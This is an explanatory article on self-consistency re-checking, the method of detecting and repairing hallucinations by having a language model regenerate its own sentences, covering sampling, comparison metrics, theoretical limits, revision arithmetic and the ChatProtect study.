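# Self-consistency re-checking: how well language models find and correct errors in their own text by writing it again

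## What it means to check a text by having the model write it again

Self-consistency re-checking is a way to look for mistakes in text that a large language model has written. The model rewrites a doubtful sentence or answers a question about it, and a person or a program compares the result with the original. If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, so the original is suspect. The method is appealing because it needs only the model itself, not a reference book, search engine or expert. But without an outside source, it can miss a mistake that appears in both versions.

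A *re-check* is one round of having the model write a statement again and comparing the new version with the original. A *claim* is a single checkable factual statement, and one sentence may contain several.

### Why the same request gives different text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Drawing tokens this way is called *sampling*, and one complete output is a *sample*. Every token affects all the later ones, so one different draw early on can lead to a quite different paragraph.

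A setting known as the temperature, *T*, controls how often the draw departs from the likeliest token. If the model gives token *i* a raw score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose a model is about to write a year, and at *T* = 1 three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At *T* = 0.5 these become 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at *T* = 2 they become 47, 33 and 19 percent. At *T* = 0 the software always takes the top candidate, which is called greedy decoding. The 60 percent year then appears in every output, and a reader cannot tell it from a year with a probability of 99 percent. Sampling several times with *T* above 0 reveals the difference.

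Even at temperature 0, a commercial service may return different text for the same request. Simon Willison (2025) quoted the company Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that the service handles many users' requests in batches whose size changes with the load. People who run a model on their own machines can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that makes even random sampling repeatable by using a fixed seed for each request, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent.

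Some products no longer let users change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 that sets a non-default temperature returns an error. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings either. Anyone re-checking text with such a model has to use its default randomness. Earlier experimenters could choose the temperature. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) generated the text under test at temperature 0 and the 20 comparison samples at temperature 1.

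### Why fluent text can be false

People usually call a model's fluent but false statement a *hallucination*. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as content that reads well but is factually inaccurate or lacks support from external evidence.

Part of the cause is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this training produces false statements even if every training document is true. The model learns grammar and spelling because they follow recurring patterns, but there is no pattern from which it could learn an obscure person's birthday. In their idealised setting, the rate of invented facts after this stage is at least roughly the share of training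 facts that appear exactly once. For example, if 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It makes few errors about country capitals because they appear many times.

Later stages of training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but most popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. A model that guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains, and developers choose models partly by these scores.

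A model's guesses tend to change from one sample to the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if the model knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn. Manakul and colleagues explain this variation in terms of probabilities. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", the model puts nearly all its probability on "footballer", because the training text mentions him so often. After "John Smith is a", it spreads its probability over many professions, so sampling can pick a different one each time.

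A model gives some other false answers every time it is sampled. Training text contains popular misconceptions, such as Alansari and Luqman's example that Thomas Edison alone invented the light bulb, and a model can learn them as firmly as facts. Because the text repeats the mistake, the model concentrates probability on the wrong answer, just as it does on "footballer". An error that the model repeats, in meaning, on every sample is called a *self-consistent error*, to distinguish it from an *inconsistent error*, where the wrong answer changes between samples.

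### The procedure, on one passage

A re-check has four steps: choose the sentences to check, regenerate them, compare the versions, and then keep, delete or rewrite each sentence. Take this invented passage about an invented bridge:

> The Varnholt Bridge opened in 1911. Its engineer, Marta Lindqvist, died on 4 March 1932. The bridge closed to cars in 1974.

Suppose the bridge did open in 1911, Lindqvist died on 19 October 1937, and cars used the bridge until 1976. Suppose also that an old newspaper article gave the closing year as 1974 and dozens of websites copied it.

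All three sentences are selected for checking because each contains a date, the kind of detail models invent. A more cautious user would check every sentence, even those without such details, but this would take more computation. The model then writes each sentence four more times without seeing the date it gave before.

| Claim | Original | Four new versions | True date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
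| Opening | 1911 | 1911, 1911, 1911, 1911 | 1911 | Kept, correctly |
| Engineer's death | 4 March 1932 | 11 June 1929; 23 May 1932; 8 January 1941; 2 March 1930 | 19 October 1937 | Flagged, correctly |
| Closure to cars | 1974 | 1974, 1974, 1974, 1974 | 1976 | Kept, wrongly |

The second sentence is now a *flagged sentence*, one that a check has marked as possibly wrong. The safest repair is to cut the date and leave "Its engineer was Marta Lindqvist". Using one of the four new dates instead would not improve the sentence, since they are all wrong too. The closing year is also still wrong, and the re-check has made matters slightly worse, because a user who takes five matching answers for confirmation will trust that year more than before.

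### What to write again

The model can regenerate the whole text, one sentence, or the answer to a question about one claim.

The user can have the model write the whole text again by repeating the original request several times. The same set of new versions can then be used to check every sentence, but they may not cover every claim. For example, a new article on the Varnholt Bridge may never mention its engineer, leaving nothing to compare with the claim about her death.

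Regenerating one sentence means keeping the text before it fixed and asking the model for only the next statement. The result depends heavily on how much of the old sentence the prompt reveals. A model that has to rephrase the old sentence will copy details such as the date, while a model that only continues the text may move on to a different subject. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, avoid both problems by supplying the subject and verb and leaving the rest blank.

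A question such as "In what year did the Varnholt Bridge close to cars?" isolates the claim completely, and short answers are easy to compare. But a person or another prompt first has to turn each claim into a question that does not contain its own answer. Questions can also contain assumptions. "When did Marta Lindqvist, the bridge's engineer, die?" tests the date but assumes that she was the engineer, so the check would miss an error about her role.

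### How to compare the versions

Counting shared words takes the least computation of any comparison, but it is a poor way to check facts. "The bridge closed to cars in 1974" and "The bridge closed to cars in 1976" differ only in the year, yet they cannot both be true. "Motor traffic ended in 1974" shares few words with the first sentence but agrees with it. BERTScore refines the comparison by using learned numerical representations of words, so that synonyms count as similar. Alansari and Luqman warn that both sorts of score often fail to track factual accuracy. Manakul and colleagues also built a small word-frequency model from the samples and measured how improbable the original sentence was under that model.

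Comparing meaning calls for something that can judge whether one statement follows from another. Researchers in language processing have a standard task for this, *natural language inference*. Given a premise and a hypothesis, a model trained on labelled pairs decides among three relations: entailment (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradiction (both cannot be true), and neutrality (neither holds). For a re-check, the new sample is the premise and the original sentence is the hypothesis. Manakul and colleagues take the model's raw scores for entailment, $z_e$, and contradiction, $z_c$, and compute

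$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\exp(z_e)+\exp(z_c)}.$$

Scores of $z_c = 2$ and $z_e = -1$, for example, give 0.95. They average these values over all the samples. The sentence about Lindqvist's death would score near 1 and the other two near 0, including the false one.

A general-purpose language model can also make the comparison. Manakul and colleagues show it a sample and a sentence and ask, "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" A yes counts as 0, a no as 1, and anything else as 0.5, and the score is again the average. If a sample never mentions the engineer's death, it does not support the date, so the model should answer no, and the sample counts against the claim. The formula above does not automatically penalize such omissions, because it leaves out the neutral score. Prompting also requires a capable model, since weaker models could not make the comparison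 reliably in early trials.

### Three neighbouring methods

In plain self-critique, the model sees its own text and judges whether it is right without first writing another version. In a re-check, the model writes a second version, ideally from a prompt that doesn't include the first, and the two appear together only when they are compared. If the model revises its answer after a self-critique with no new evidence, tool or outside feedback, researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction*.

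*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "self-consistency" for a form of majority voting on arithmetic and commonsense questions. The model works through a problem many times, 40 in the main experiments, and the most common final answer is chosen. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct lines of thought, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Unlike a re-check, the vote always returns an answer and doesn't flag possible errors. It also needs answers that a program can count. Wang and colleagues noted that the idea could extend to free text given a good measure of whether two passages agree or contradict each other, which the comparison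 methods above try to supply. The term has since widened to mean how much a model's repeated samples agree in meaning.

An *external check* uses something beyond the model, such as a document, a search, a tool, another model or a person. It can catch the false closing year if the searcher finds the bridge's records rather than one of the copied articles. But a check against a database can settle only the claims that the database covers.

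### Measuring how well a check works

A small real example supplies the counts. Kalai and colleagues tried a minimal re-check in 2026 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answered each question twice, independently. The same model then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If so, the first answer stood; otherwise the model abstained. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the share of right answers fell from 71 to 61 percent. A second published score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and the gap between the two scores puts wrong answers at about 28 percent before the check and 9 percent after it. On the assumption that the first of the two answers is as good as an ordinary one, 100 questions divide roughly like this (the model gave no answer to the hundredth in the first place):

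| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Right answers | 10 | 61 | 71 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are wrong, here 19 of 29, or 66 percent. *Recall* is the share of wrong items that the check flags, here 19 of 28, or 68 percent. A check that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so researchers often report *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. F1 here is 67 percent.

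Precision depends heavily on how many of the answers are wrong. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the same arithmetic gives about 44 wrong answers, of which the check flagged 30, and 49 right ones, of which it flagged 7. The check was no better at telling wrong answers from right ones, since recall is again 68 percent and it again flagged about 14 percent of the right answers. Precision rises to 81 percent because a larger share of the answers were wrong.

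Many checks give a score instead of a yes or no, so the user must choose a threshold above which to flag an item. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The SimpleQA re-check has an AUROC of about 0.77 for both models, because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are.

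The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the share of items that are of the kind being sought. The curve plots precision against recall as one lowers the threshold. Random scores give an area equal to that share, so an area means little until one knows the share. In the test set of Manakul and colleagues, 1,392 of 1,908 sentences contained an error, so guessing scores 72.96 out of 100 at finding the false sentences and 27.04 at finding the true ones.

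## Theory: what disagreement proves, what agreement does not, and when revision pays

### What a contradiction proves

If a sentence and its new version contradict each other, at least one of them is false, and we can know this without an outside source. The contradiction does not show which version is wrong, and often both are, as with the dates of the engineer's death in the Varnholt Bridge example.

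More versions allow a stronger conclusion. The five dates in that example all differed, so at least four had to be false. If the model wrote all five under the same conditions, the original was no more likely than the others to be true, so its chance of being true was at most one in five.

Two test-takers who disagree on any question cannot both have perfect scores, but if they agree on every question, they could still have any score from zero to perfect. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds on this asymmetry to develop a formal logic for grading without an answer key. The logic covers only questions with a finite list of answers, so it applies to a judge's yes or no but not directly to free text.

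The rate of disagreement also sets an upper limit on accuracy. If a model answers every question twice and the two answers conflict on a share *d* of the questions, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *d*/2, because at most one answer in each conflicting pair is right. In the SimpleQA re-check by Kalai and colleagues, about 29 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's answers conflicted with the second answer, which limits its accuracy to about 85 percent. Its actual accuracy was 71 percent. The limit is loose because two matching answers can both be wrong, and so can two conflicting answers.

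Mündler and colleagues go further and write that removing the conflicting information from a contradictory pair "strictly decreases non-factuality". That is true of the pair, because at least one of the two sentences is false and removing the disputed detail from both removes that falsehood. But only the original sentence is in the published text, so the edit removes a falsehood from the text only if the original is false. If the original is true, the edit removes correct information, since the false version was never in the text.

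One of their examples shows this. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, correctly wrote that the television series *Black Mirror* debuted on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. In its second version, the model wrote that the series debuted on Netflix in 2011. The edited sentence mentions only the move to Netflix, so the edit removed a correct fact without removing an error. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the first sentence of a pair may be the right one, but they still describe the edit as improving factuality.

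Their annotations give a rough idea of how often this could happen. Both sentences were non-factual in 63.1 percent of ChatGPT's contradictions, so the original could have been true in the other 36.9 percent. If the true sentence was equally likely to be the first or the second, the original was true in about 18 percent. Both the 36.9 and the 18 percent could be too low, because the annotators marked a sentence as non-factual whenever they found no support for it online, and 35.2 percent of the contradictions could not be settled using online text.

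### What agreement measures

Suppose each new sample repeats the original answer with probability *p*, independently of the other samples. The probability that *k* samples all repeat it is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times, or $p^k$. A strict check keeps the answer only if that happens. With five samples, it gives these results:

| Original answer | *p* | Kept ($p^5$) | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
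| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 59% | 41% |
| Right | 0.6 | 8% | 92% |
| Right | 0.9 | 59% | 41% |

The check catches nearly every error of the first kind but misses most errors with *p* = 0.9. It also wrongly flags most right answers with *p* = 0.6. The formula does not account for whether an answer is right, so the check flags right and wrong answers with the same *p* at the same rate. Taking 20 samples would raise that rate at *p* = 0.9 to 88 percent, for right and wrong answers alike.

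A looser rule could keep any answer that at least three of the five samples repeat. It would wrongly flag 32 percent of right answers with *p* = 0.6, down from 92 percent, but it would also miss 16 percent of wrong answers with *p* = 0.3 and 99 percent of those with *p* = 0.9. With very many samples, a majority rule keeps every answer whose *p* is above one half and flags every answer whose *p* is below it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the same effect in majority voting, where the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong, as samples accumulate. More sampling gives a better estimate of *p*, which describes the model's behaviour, but adds no information about the bridge.

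In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) distinguish three easily confused properties. Uncertainty is the spread of possible answers to a prompt. Consistency, which a re-check measures, is the stability of the model's behaviour across several outputs. Confidence is how strongly the available signals point to one particular answer being correct.

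Agreement is still evidence of truth if right answers repeat more often than wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

$$\frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

In the Gemini re-check, the second answer agreed with about 61 of 71 right answers (86 percent) and 9 of 28 wrong ones (32 percent). Agreement was therefore about 2.7 times as likely when the first answer was right, and it raised the odds of a right answer from 2.5 to 1 to nearly 7 to 1. That makes agreement useful evidence but far from proof, since about 9 of the 70 answers it supported were wrong.

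How strongly agreement suggests a right answer can depend on how the model produces its answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew 74,944 samples on five benchmarks, with and without reasoning before the answer. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning. If the different wrong answers make up shares $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ of the total, two wrong answers drawn independently match with probability $\sum q_i^2$. This is 10 percent for ten equally common wrong answers, and at least 81 percent if one wrong answer has a 90 percent share. On questions with an unlimited range of answers, reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to between 43 and 65 percent of the number without it. Matching answers are therefore weaker evidence of correctness with reasoning than without it, unless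 reasoning makes right answers more repeatable to the same degree.

### Why repeated samples are not independent evidence

The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for trusting a majority. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. The theorem applies to repeated samples from a language model only if the samples meet the same conditions. If its errors were independent, a model that is wrong 20 percent of the time would be wrong five times in a row with probability $0.2^5$, or 0.03 percent.

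But suppose the model always errs on the same fifth of the questions and never on the rest. Then all five samples are wrong together on 20 percent of questions. The formula $p^k$ still holds for each question, since every sample is a separate draw, but $p$ has to be the error rate on that question. The user doesn't know that rate, and the model's average error rate is the wrong substitute when the rate differs from question to question.

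*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, expresses this as an effective number of votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where *N* is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which correlation raises by the factor in the denominator. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number counts as only 3.3. In the example with the unlucky fifth, ρ is 1 and five samples count as one. An obvious remedy is to give each attempt a different problem-solving strategy, but the report concludes that this does not work.

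The jury theorem has a version for correlated errors, which *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) credits to Bay and Yearick (2026). *When More Sampling Hurts* gives the limit for questions with one right answer and one common wrong one. As the number of attempts grows, majority-vote accuracy approaches the share of questions that a single attempt gets right more than half the time.

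Samples also depend on one another through shared text. When a model regenerates one sentence with the preceding text fixed, every sample starts from the same words. Suppose the Varnholt passage already stated, incorrectly, that the bridge carried cars for 63 years after opening in 1911. The model can now get 1974 by addition. If that raises the probability of writing 1974 from 0.3 to 0.9, the chance that five new versions all give 1974 rises from 0.2 percent to 59 percent. This agreement reflects the earlier mistake and adds no evidence about the closing year. Asking the question in a fresh conversation removes the shared text, but the samples still share the model's training.

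### Formal limits on detection

Some errors are impossible to detect from a model's outputs, however many one collects. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) proves this for models that list the objects in an image, but the argument is general. If a model's outputs have the same probabilities in two possible worlds, but its report is acceptable in only one, then any rule based only on outputs must accept the report equally often in both.

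The year the Varnholt Bridge closed to cars is such a case. A model that learned the year from the copied article writes the same text whether the true year is 1974 or 1976, so regenerating the sentence any number of times would not show which year is correct.

The result also covers worlds that are almost alike. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. A check's acceptance rates in the two worlds can differ by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.05, a check that accepts the true date 95 percent of the time must accept the false one at least 90 percent of the time.

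*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar result about choosing among proposals. Suppose a model proposes one of *M* actions, exactly one of which is bad, and its probability of proposing any given action doesn't depend on which one is bad. A fraction (*M* − 1)/*M* of the proposals is good, but even unlimited samples give a selector no information about which action to avoid.

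Both proofs assume that the outputs do not vary with the fact in question. But training text often reflects the facts, and then the outputs differ between the two worlds and a re-check can use that difference. The theorems therefore allow checks that work on many errors but rule out a check that works on all of them.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector could learn from true statements alone to tell if a model ever produces false ones. Their framework assumes a countable list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements true in it. At each step the detector receives one more true statement and may check whether the model can produce particular statements. It succeeds if its answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct. They proved that a detector can succeed exactly when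 a learner could identify the true world from the same examples, and earlier work had shown that such identification is impossible for most collections of worlds.

Suppose a model can produce every statement in an infinite list. In one possible world all the statements are true, and in each of the others exactly one is false. After a million true statements, a detector cannot determine whether a missing statement is false or has not come up yet. If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, the false one, if there is one, will eventually appear. Karbasi and colleagues proved that with such labels detection is possible for every countable collection of worlds.

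They assume that every statement is plainly true or false, that the true examples contain no mistakes, and that the detector has unlimited time. They argue that the task is harder in practice, where none of these assumptions holds. However, their theorem concerns a detector that must reach a permanently correct verdict on everything the model can produce. It does not rule out a re-check that rates false sentences as more suspect than true ones more often than chance, which would be enough to be useful. Similarly, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that although models provably err on infinitely many inputs, those inputs can together have an arbitrarily small probability. Achieving this may take an enormous amount of training data.

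Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how close existing checks come to the limit in *Verify when Uncertain*. They sampled several answers to each question and scored how far every answer entailed every other. They then trained a small neural network, on answers already labelled right or wrong, to find the best way of turning this grid of scores into a verdict, and used its AUROC as an estimate of the ceiling. The best existing method came close to that estimate for three models from 2023 and 2024 on two sets of questions. The ceiling is an estimate, and it applies only to methods that reduce the samples to such a grid.

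Adding a second model's answers raised the ceiling, sometimes even when the second model was weaker. The reason is clearest in the extreme case where the second model is always right, because the first model's rate of agreement with it then equals the first model's accuracy.

### When revision pays

Detecting errors is only half the task if the model then rewrites its answers, because a revision can also spoil an answer that was right. Let *a* be the share of claims that are right at the start. The *recovery rate*, *r*, is the share of initially wrong claims that revision repairs, and the *harm rate*, *h*, is the share of initially right claims that it makes wrong. Out of *N* claims, (1 − *a*)*N* start wrong and revision repairs a share *r* of them. The other *aN* start right, and revision spoils a share *h*. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by *N* gives

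$$\text{accuracy change} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

This is bookkeeping and not a model of behaviour, so it holds exactly for any set of claims that someone grades before and after by the same standard. Accuracy rises only if

$$\frac{r}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. It is 1 at 50 percent accuracy, 3 at 75 percent, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. The same revision procedure can therefore help a weak text and damage a good one. Here is what a recovery rate of 40 percent and a harm rate of 3 percent do to two sets of 200 claims:

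| | 10 wrong at the start | 50 wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 4 | 20 |
| Harmful changes | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Accuracy before | 95% | 75% |
| Accuracy after | 94.15% | 82.75% |

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that at 95 percent accuracy, no recovery rate can offset a harm rate above 1/19, or 5.3 percent. Even repairing all ten wrong claims would not make up for spoiling eleven right ones. The requirement is stricter for a user who minds a new error more than an old one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 29 models, uses the same identity and adds a weight λ for the harm of a bad change relative to the benefit of a repair. If computation is ignored, λ multiplies the break-even ratio, so λ = 2 raises it from 19 to 38 at 95 percent accuracy.

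Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to work out the two rates. Reitich reanalysed an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 went from 191 to 183 right answers on 200 school mathematics problems after one round of intrinsic self-correction. The net loss of eight could have come from no repairs and eight harmful changes, nine repairs and 17 harmful changes, or anything in between, so the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

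The rates are also not fixed properties of a model. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solutions. With solutions from Mistral, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. When the two swapped roles, Mistral repaired 263 of 327 and spoiled 10 of 173. The rates also depend on the mix of problems. In the second arrangement, accuracy predictions based on rates from one sample were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on a new sample with the same mix, but by 7.1 points when the new problems all had the same depth (number of nested operations). Rates measured on short biographies therefore may not hold for legal citations.

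Repeating the revision does not escape the arithmetic. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats each question as moving between a right and a wrong state, with fixed probabilities and only the latest answer in view. In terms of *r* and *h*, the probability of a right answer approaches

$$\frac{r}{r+h}.$$

If every claim has a recovery rate of 40 percent and a harm rate of 3 percent, repeated revision moves a text's accuracy towards a limit of 93 percent. Accuracy rises if it starts at 75 percent and falls if it starts at 95. Each round closes 43 percent of the remaining gap.

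### Revising only the flagged sentences

Most re-checks revise only what they flag. Let $f_w$ be the share of wrong claims that the check flags and $f_r$ the share of right claims that it flags, and let *r* and *h* now be the recovery and harm rates among flagged claims. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, extend the identity accordingly:

$$\text{accuracy change} = (1-a)\,f_w\,r - a\,f_r\,h.$$

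Revision now pays if

$$\frac{f_w}{f_r} > \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{h}{r}.$$

In the earlier example of 200 claims with 10 wrong, a check that performed as it did for Gemini on SimpleQA would flag 68 percent of the wrong claims (6.8) and 14 percent of the right ones (26.6). Revision would then repair 2.7 of the flagged wrong claims and, at a harm rate of 3 percent, spoil 0.8 of the flagged right ones. The result would be a net gain of 1.9 claims, compared with the earlier net loss of 1.7.

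That calculation makes the check look better than it is, because it applies the harm rate for all right claims to the flagged ones. The check flags a right claim because the model gave a different answer at least once. If the revision is a fresh draw and the right answer has *p* = 0.6, the harm rate among those claims is 40 percent. Revision then spoils 10.6 right claims and repairs 2.7 wrong ones. With *r* and *h* both at 40 percent, the check would have to flag wrong claims 19 times as often as right ones for revision to break even, but it flags them about five times as often.

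If errors are flagged perfectly, revision cannot spoil right answers. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise only the answers that the answer key showed to be wrong, and its score rose from 191 to 195. Reitich notes that the model must have repaired exactly four answers, since no right answer could change. But an answer key is an external check, and a user who had one would not need the model to find its own errors.

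Chen and colleagues looked for cases in which a model's own confidence was reliable enough to choose which answers to revise. They tested 29 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, and required a gain of at least one percentage point, because a check can always avoid a loss by flagging almost nothing. The smallest models made many errors, but their confidence was a poor predictor of which answers were wrong. The larger models' confidence was a better predictor, but revision rarely changed the substance of their answers. Revision was marginally worthwhile for only one combination, and its gain was negligible on problems held back for a final test.

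They also found that much apparent self-correction comes from whether the grading program can read the answer. A model may run out of space before stating its final answer, and the program then marks it wrong. If the second attempt reaches the final answer, the program records a repair even though the reasoning has not improved. These format effects outweighed real changes of answer in the 12 combinations where the program often could not read an answer. When Chen and colleagues forced models to state an answer from the reasoning already written, the format effect shrank by a median of 71 percent. Recovery and harm rates are meaningful only for answers that the program could read both times.

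Deleting flagged claims avoids new errors but also removes true claims. In the example with 200 claims, deletion would remove 6.8 false claims and 26.6 true ones, or about four true claims for every false one. The share of right claims would rise from 95 to 98 percent. That share rises whenever the check flags wrong claims at a higher rate than right ones. Mündler and colleagues' claim about removing conflicts is therefore defensible as a statement about averages, if the reader cares about the accuracy of what remains and not about what is missing.

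## Experiment: regenerating each sentence and removing contradictions

The procedure in the Varnholt example closely follows a method that Mündler and three colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2023. They had language models write short encyclopedia-style descriptions and then write each sentence a second time, and they removed the details on which the two versions conflicted. They released the program, ChatProtect, as a website and as open code. The four models they tested (GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama-2-70B-chat and Vicuna-13B) are obsolete, so the error rates below don't describe current models. The study still matters because it covers every step from a doubtful sentence to an edited text, and because its scores are easy to misread.

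### The algorithm

In ChatProtect, a generator writes the text and the second versions, and a judge compares and edits them. One model can fill both roles. In their conference slides, Mündler and colleagues illustrate the steps with a description of Thomas Chapais, a Canadian historian. The generator gave his birthplace as Saint-Denis-sur-Richelieu, Quebec.

1. An extraction program turns the sentence into a triple, which consists of a subject ("He"), a relation ("was born in") and an object (the town).
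2. ChatProtect hides the object. It gives the generator the text that came before the sentence, together with the subject and the relation, and tells it to continue the text so that it fills the gap. This time the generator named another town, Saint-Denis-de-la-Bouteillerie.
3. The judge receives the preceding text and both sentences, reasons about whether they contradict each other, and concludes with a yes or a no.
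4. After a yes, the judge removes the contradictory information and keeps the rest. The edited sentence was "He was born in Quebec."
5. ChatProtect repeats the process on the edited text for up to three rounds and then drops any sentence that still conflicts with its second version.

The judge's verdict on Chapais's birthplace was correct, but its explanation contained an error. According to the explanation, both sentences agreed on where he had studied law, but the second sentence, as printed in the slides, doesn't mention his studies.

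Repeating the process catches more errors because each round generates a new second version of each sentence. It also makes true claims more likely to be flagged. If the generator repeats a true claim 90 percent of the time, three independent rounds have a 27 percent chance of flagging it at least once. Later rounds start from the shortened text, so they can't restore a detail that an earlier round removed.

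### How much the prompt should reveal

The second step is the hardest to get right because the generator needs enough guidance to write about Chapais's birthplace rather than, say, his education, but would probably copy the town if it saw the old sentence. The triple keeps it on topic without revealing the old answer.

However, a triple can contain assumptions, just as a question can. The description of Chapais also called him the first chairman of Canada's National Battlefields Commission, appointed in 1908. A prompt that leaves only the year blank assumes he was chairman, while a different triple from the same sentence could leave the office blank instead. How the extraction program divides each sentence therefore determines which claims are tested.

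### When deletion is the right repair

One of the study's examples is a description of William T. Freeman, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model gave one birth year in the description and a different one when it rewrote the sentence, and both were wrong. Removing the year left the description less complete but with one less error.

Deletion suits this kind of error because a model that gives two different birth years probably doesn't have the right one available, and a third attempt would probably be another guess. But ChatProtect also deletes text in cases like the *Black Mirror* example, where the edit removed a true fact.

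### Design and results

The main experiment used 360 descriptions of 30 entities, an average of three per model for each entity. Human annotators labeled which sentence pairs were contradictory, so the researchers could measure the judge's accuracy against those labels.

Between 15.7 and 22.9 percent of sentences contradicted their second version, depending on the generator, with ChatGPT at 17.7 percent. With ChatGPT as the judge, detection reached an F1 of about 80 percent, and the edits removed 76 to 90 percent of the contradictions. Open models had weak recall as judges, so they left many contradictions in place. The method therefore needs both a generator that produces contradictions and a judge that can recognise them, which made it hard to run the whole process well on one's own computer in 2023.

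The method also used far more tokens than the original text contained, 79 times as many for detection and 90 times as many for mitigation. For a 250-token description, that is roughly 20,000 tokens for detection and 22,500 for mitigation. Much of this is repetition, because the prompts for each sentence include the text before it. A text twice as long needs about twice as many prompts, each with about twice as much preceding text, so the number of repeated tokens roughly quadruples. Checking a long report this way would therefore take far more tokens per page than checking a paragraph.

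### What the scores measure

The F1 of 80 percent measures how well the judge recognised contradictions between two sentences, not how well ChatProtect recognised false sentences. If the generator made the same mistake twice, "no contradiction" counted as the correct verdict in the F1 score, even though both sentences were false.

The measures of success after editing have the same limitation. Deleting enough text will remove any contradiction, so Mündler and colleagues also measured how much informative content survived. However, they counted content as informative if it was not contradictory. By that standard, the false closing year of the Varnholt Bridge counts as informative content that the edit preserved, because the model repeated it every time. They also measured fluency, using perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a language model), but fluent text can be false. None of these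 measures compares the number of true claims before and after the edit.

The annotations allow a rough estimate of how many of ChatGPT's contradicted originals were true. Both versions were false in 63.1 percent of its contradictions. If the original was the true version in half of the rest, about 18 percent of those originals were true. About 177 of every 1,000 sentences contradicted their second version, so about 33 of these would be true and 144 false.

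Suppose the judge had 80 percent precision and 80 percent recall, which gives the reported F1. It would find 142 of the 177 contradictions. On the even split, its edits would affect about 116 false originals and 26 true ones. It would also flag about 35 sentences that did not conflict with their second version, and these figures do not show how many of those were true. If the assumptions hold, the method would act on at least four false sentences for each true one among the contradictions it found, but the ratio among all flagged sentences could be much lower.

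| Per 1,000 ChatGPT sentences (estimate) | Original false | Original true | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction found, sentence edited | 116 | 26 | |
| Contradiction missed | 28 | 7 | |
| No contradiction, flagged anyway | | | 35 |
| No contradiction, not flagged | | | 788 |

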